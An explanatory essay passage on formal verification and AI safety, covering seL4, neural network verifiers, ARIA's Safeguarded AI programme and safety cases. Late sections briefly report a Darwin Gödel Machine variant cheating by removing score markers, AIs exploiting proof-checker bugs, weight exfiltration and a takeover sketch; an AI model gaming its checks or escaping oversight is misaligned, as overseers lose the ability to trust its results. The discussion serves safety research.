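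The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, the proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines for each line of code it covers. The project took about 25 person-years. Around twelve went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest went into reusable tools and libraries. Counting all 25, the team verified 300 lines per person-year. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 3,300 person-years.

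About 80% of the properties the team proved were about preserving invariants, the kind of property Yudkowsky wanted for an AI's goals. One invariant might be that every link in a list of waiting programs points to the right neighbor. Any instruction that writes to memory could damage the list, so the team had to show that nothing in the kernel does, rather than check only the code that manages the list. To keep the proof manageable, they designed the kernel to run on a single processor, keep interrupts mostly off while its own code ran, and leave device drivers outside. An invariant about an AI's goals would likewise have to hold through everything the AI's code can do, and today's AI companies don't design their models to make such a proof easy.

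Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists extensions of the proof to system initialisation, high-level security properties, several hardware platforms and the binary code that the processor runs. As the blog microkerneldude explains, verifying the binary means that a faulty or sabotaged compiler can no longer invalidate the result.

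The hardware assumption is harder to remove. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which read secret data by exploiting the way processors run some instructions early and by timing access to memory. The 2009 proof does not cover timing, so it could not rule out these attacks.

The theorem also doesn't cover the programs that run on seL4, and the kernel would run an unfriendly AI as correctly as any other program. The designers moved decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel, so they only had to prove that the mechanism works, "not that the user-level policy makes sense".

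Within these limits, the proof has been useful in practice. In a programme called HACMS, the American defense research agency DARPA had attackers try to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter, that had formally verified components. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on formal methods, that the components, including seL4, held up.

### Trained neural networks

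The seL4 team knew what every line of their code was for, but nobody writes the rules inside a trained neural network. A verifier therefore has to start from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most work in this field checks only whether a network's label for a particular picture can change when each pixel changes by no more than a small amount.

Suppose a tiny network looks at two pixels with brightness *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4. Its first unit computes *a* − *b*, and its second computes *a* + *b* − 0.8. Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The network then subtracts the second output from the first, adds 0.15, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive. Here the total is 0.15. To prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.05 can't alter the label, a verifier could go through these steps:

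1. It finds the range of each unit. Both can vary between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. It combines the worst values, 0.1 for the first unit and 0.3 for the second. The total could then be −0.05, so this rough method can't prove the claim.
3. It takes into account that both units depend on the same pixels. Since neither unit's result can be negative here, the total is exactly 0.95 − 2*b*. With *b* at most 0.45, the total is at least 0.05, and the label is always "cat".

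The third step is harder when a unit's result may be positive or negative, because the verifier may have to consider each case separately. With 300 such units, there are up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of them in large groups, but the work can still grow very quickly.

Some proofs cover more than the inputs close to one example. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300 units each that were meant to help drones avoid collisions. One property they proved was that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for the advice "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit, where a low score counts in favor of the advice. They could give an exact statement of this property because the network's only inputs were five numbers, including the distance between the two aircraft and the speed of each.

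Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the field's yearly competition from 2021 to 2025, can handle image networks with millions of weights. But large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and in early 2026 methods for verifying them were still mostly left to future research.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to name the largest of a few numbers. They then proved lower limits on how often the answers were right. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are only about 17 million inputs, so a computer can try them all. They also looked for shorter proofs based on an understanding of how the network finds its answer. These proofs tended to give weaker limits, partly because many small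 unexplained errors added up.

Trying every input is infeasible for a real language model. If it reads 1,000 words and each can be any of 50,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs. A proof about such a model therefore requires the kind of understanding that Gross and colleagues found hard to use even for a toy model.

All these theorems are about the outputs of a network with fixed weights. More training produces a different network, which has to be verified from scratch. Proving goal stability would require identifying the part of the network that represents the goal, specifying exactly what the goal refers to, and showing that every later network will keep it. The image verifiers do none of this, so making them much faster would not be enough to prove goal stability.

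### World model, specification and verifier

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro revived the demand for proof in *Provably Safe Systems*, subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". Like Yudkowsky, they relied on the fact that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. People could ask a powerful AI they didn't trust for a program and a proof that the program is safe, check the proof with a simple verifier, and run the program only if the proof passed. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted hardware that would not run anything without such a proof.

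David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalized the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and divided it into three parts. A greenhouse can illustrate them. Its controller uses the main heater and switches to a spare if the main one breaks down.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Here it states that whichever heater is on breaks down with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each night, that nobody can repair either for 100 nights, and that there is frost only if both are broken.
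- The specification describes which effects are acceptable. Here it requires the probability of frost during the 100 nights to be no more than 1%.
- The verifier checks a proof, often called a certificate, that the controller meets the specification in this world model.

A certificate can be a formula for a risk score. With *n* nights left, let the score be *n*²/2,000,000 while both heaters work, *n*/1,000 when only one works, and 1 when neither does. The verifier checks that the average score never rises from one night to the next. For example, with one working heater and 50 nights left, the score is 0.05. After the next night, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0.049, so the average is 0.04995, which is slightly lower.

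The score starts at 0.005, so its average after 100 nights is at most 0.005. Because the score is never negative and is 1 in every history that ends in frost, the probability of frost is at most 0.5%. The actual probability is about 0.46%. The verifier doesn't have to list the possible histories, and it doesn't matter who thought of the formula.

This is the martingale that a critic of MIRI proposed in 2013, except that the score measures risk instead of quality. At the time, nobody could say what the score would measure for an AI or how to calculate it. The greenhouse is an easy case because its world contains only two heaters. For more complicated systems, Ammann hopes to train neural networks to find the score and have a small trusted program check it.

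The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. A power cut would stop both heaters at once, and the plants would freeze even though the proof was valid. Designers can allow for some ignorance by using a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but the guarantee may then be too weak to be useful. If the chance of a breakdown could be as high as 1 in 100 each night, the same method can guarantee only that the probability of frost is at most 50%.

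Unlike the Institute's plan from the 2000s, this approach tries to limit what an AI does to the world, whatever the AI's goals are. The AI that designs the heating controller could have terrible goals, as long as the verifier accepts only safe controllers. The approach also avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, because people run a verifier that doesn't change, and the AI does not have to trust its own proofs or those of a successor.

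But the newer approach applies proof to the outside world, where Yudkowsky thought it would work worst. He wanted to use proof inside the chip and probabilities for the world outside it. He also wanted an AI that would be safe even when nobody could control it, whereas the newer approach depends on the AI being unable to act except through the verifier. This approach may be more practical for limited tasks such as running a power grid, which engineers can already model well. For an AI with broad power to act in the world, it needs a world model and a definition of harm, and nobody has either.

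### ARIA's programme

Dalrymple had the chance to try this approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs, and ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme followed in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it against such guarantees.

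The programme had three parts, for tools, machine learning and applications, and two have changed a great deal. In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part shortly before the deadline for teams to apply. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably acquire many of the abilities he needed without ARIA's help. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have selected none of the teams.

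ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications in areas such as energy networks and made cybersecurity the main focus. By May 2026 Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and she considered timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. She redirected the work towards making society more resilient, and expected the programme to end in late 2027.

ARIA reorganised its research portfolio in August 2026 and moved the programme into an area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", but the old remit continues in full and no active funding changed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also invited more teams to apply, and each award is £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

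The teams have to build security software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA has a separate group attack each system to test for gaps in what the teams have proved, because a good attacker may find an attack that the specification leaves out, which a proof can't reveal.

Keystone, one of the funded projects, concerns the software that runs language models for many customers at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project's aim as strong, machine-checked guarantees of correctness. These matter because a fault might shut down a service that businesses and governments depend on, or expose one customer's data to another using the same processor. The proof would not cover what the model tells its users.

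*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests other properties worth proving, such as complete and unaltered logs, or a limit on how much data an AI agent can upload. An upload limit could make it much harder to steal a model. If the weights take up a terabyte and the network provably lets out no more than a gigabyte a day, copying them through that network would take nearly three years. But even a small upload can do harm. In Yudkowsky's sketch of a hard takeoff, the AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory. The sequence for a protein with 300 amino acids has 900 letters and fits into 225 bytes.

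### Dickson's objection and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that supporters of these proposals promised far more than proof could provide. A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world also needs an accurate model of the world and accurate measurements to put into it. For the AI threats that people worry about most, the model would have to cover things like human bodies and societies, which are much too complex to model accurately enough. He did not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon.

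He also pointed out that a guarantee about a machine is harder to pass on than a mathematical proof. Anyone with a computer can check a proof, but someone who buys a robot with a proof of safety also has to know that the robot is the one the proof describes and that nobody has altered it. Ammann, who supports the approach, accepts that how to give people who did not do the verification good reason to believe it applies to their system is an open problem.

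Some readers replied that proofs are useful for parts of a system even if nobody can prove much about the whole. If engineers verify one component, they can reuse the result in every system that contains it, provided the proofs fit together. Another reader, familiar with chip design, wrote that engineers often verify the smaller parts formally and still run random tests on the larger design. One team had divided up the problem and proved a high-precision division circuit correct in 7.5 hours of computing.

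These replies defend a more modest use of proof than the one Dickson attacked. He was right that a proof can't guarantee that a powerful AI will do no harm in the real world, and it would be misleading to present the greenhouse certificate as close to such a guarantee. But his argument doesn't apply to verified kernels, encryption or network limits, because their specifications are about computers. It applies only partly to the Institute's old aim, since a proof that an AI keeps its goal needs no model of human bodies. Such a proof does need a formula for the goal, though, and writing one that means what people intend may well require that model.

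### What AI-written proofs change

In 2005 Yudkowsky hoped that an AI would one day choose its own lemmas, and AI systems have begun to do this kind of work. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes software that takes cryptographic code from real products, written in the programming language Rust, and translates it into Lean, a proof assistant. Existing libraries supply the mathematical definitions that the code should match, and two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, complete the proofs.

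OpenAI took 17 hours to verify in Lean a 166-page mathematics paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or about 800 per page. That would be roughly 75 years of work for one person, three times the effort that went into seL4.

Cook's estimate is rough, because he assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort to formalize as a page of an undergraduate textbook. It also compares people's working hours with the time a computer system took, so the difference in cost may be much smaller than the difference in time. Even so, the main practical objection to formal proof was the labor it required, and that objection is weakening.

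The same might happen with software. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to use AI to verify critical infrastructure in days instead of years. The company says it has yet to show this at scale. RAND, the American research organisation that funds the project, has also examined whether formal methods could secure the computer systems on which AI runs. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) opens that question to public discussion.

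Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that people can use these proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them, because the proof checker rejects every invalid one. Dalrymple expects cheating to be harder than with ordinary tests, because the AI has to prove that its program is correct in all cases, not only in those somebody thought to test.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on LessWrong, argues that formal work can be shoddy, contrary to a common assumption. Proof assistants were developed among people who wanted correct proofs. A mathematician may never come across a bug in the checker, but an AI that tries millions of ways to get a proof accepted might. A variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated in a similar way by removing the markers that its score depended on.

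A bad specification is a more likely problem than a bug in the checker. Suppose the specification for a greenhouse controller requires the heater to be on whenever the temperature is both below −5 and above 5 degrees. No temperature meets that condition, so every controller satisfies the specification, including one that never turns the heater on. The proof is short and valid. A person would notice the mistake in one sentence but might miss it in 10,000 lines of definitions.

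Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. Ammann agrees that trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that help people inspect both. She also wants people and AIs to write specifications together. This may be unavoidable for large systems, but it weakens the claim that nobody has to trust the AI, because checking the proof is not enough if an AI helped decide what the theorem states.

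Making proofs easier to produce would help with the parts of the Friendly AI problem that are already precise. For example, an AI could prove that a faster version of its planning code returns the same plans. Yudkowsky's other tasks, turning a human intention into a formula and choosing a good intention, would be as hard as before. The AIs that can find these proofs are also trained neural networks, and nobody can prove anything comparable about their own goals.

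### Safety cases

AI developers can't prove that their models are safe, so they have increasingly turned to safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which extends the idea to the period before deployment. This is important for an AI that might change itself, because it could do damage before anyone decides whether to release it.

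A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe while the company trains it", and divides it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as tests, expert judgment or formal proofs. If the main claim depends on ten smaller ones, and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%. Replacing the test behind one claim with a perfect proof would lower this limit only to 9%.

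*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes four arguments a developer might make that an AI is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, other measures are strong enough to stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or a credible AI adviser judges it safe. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models become more capable. Goal stability belongs under the third, which would require developers to know what a model will do when it has options it never had in testing.

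Safety cases can fail badly when the people preparing them already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A safety case depends on human readers to notice a missing step, whereas a proof checker would reject it however confident the writers were.
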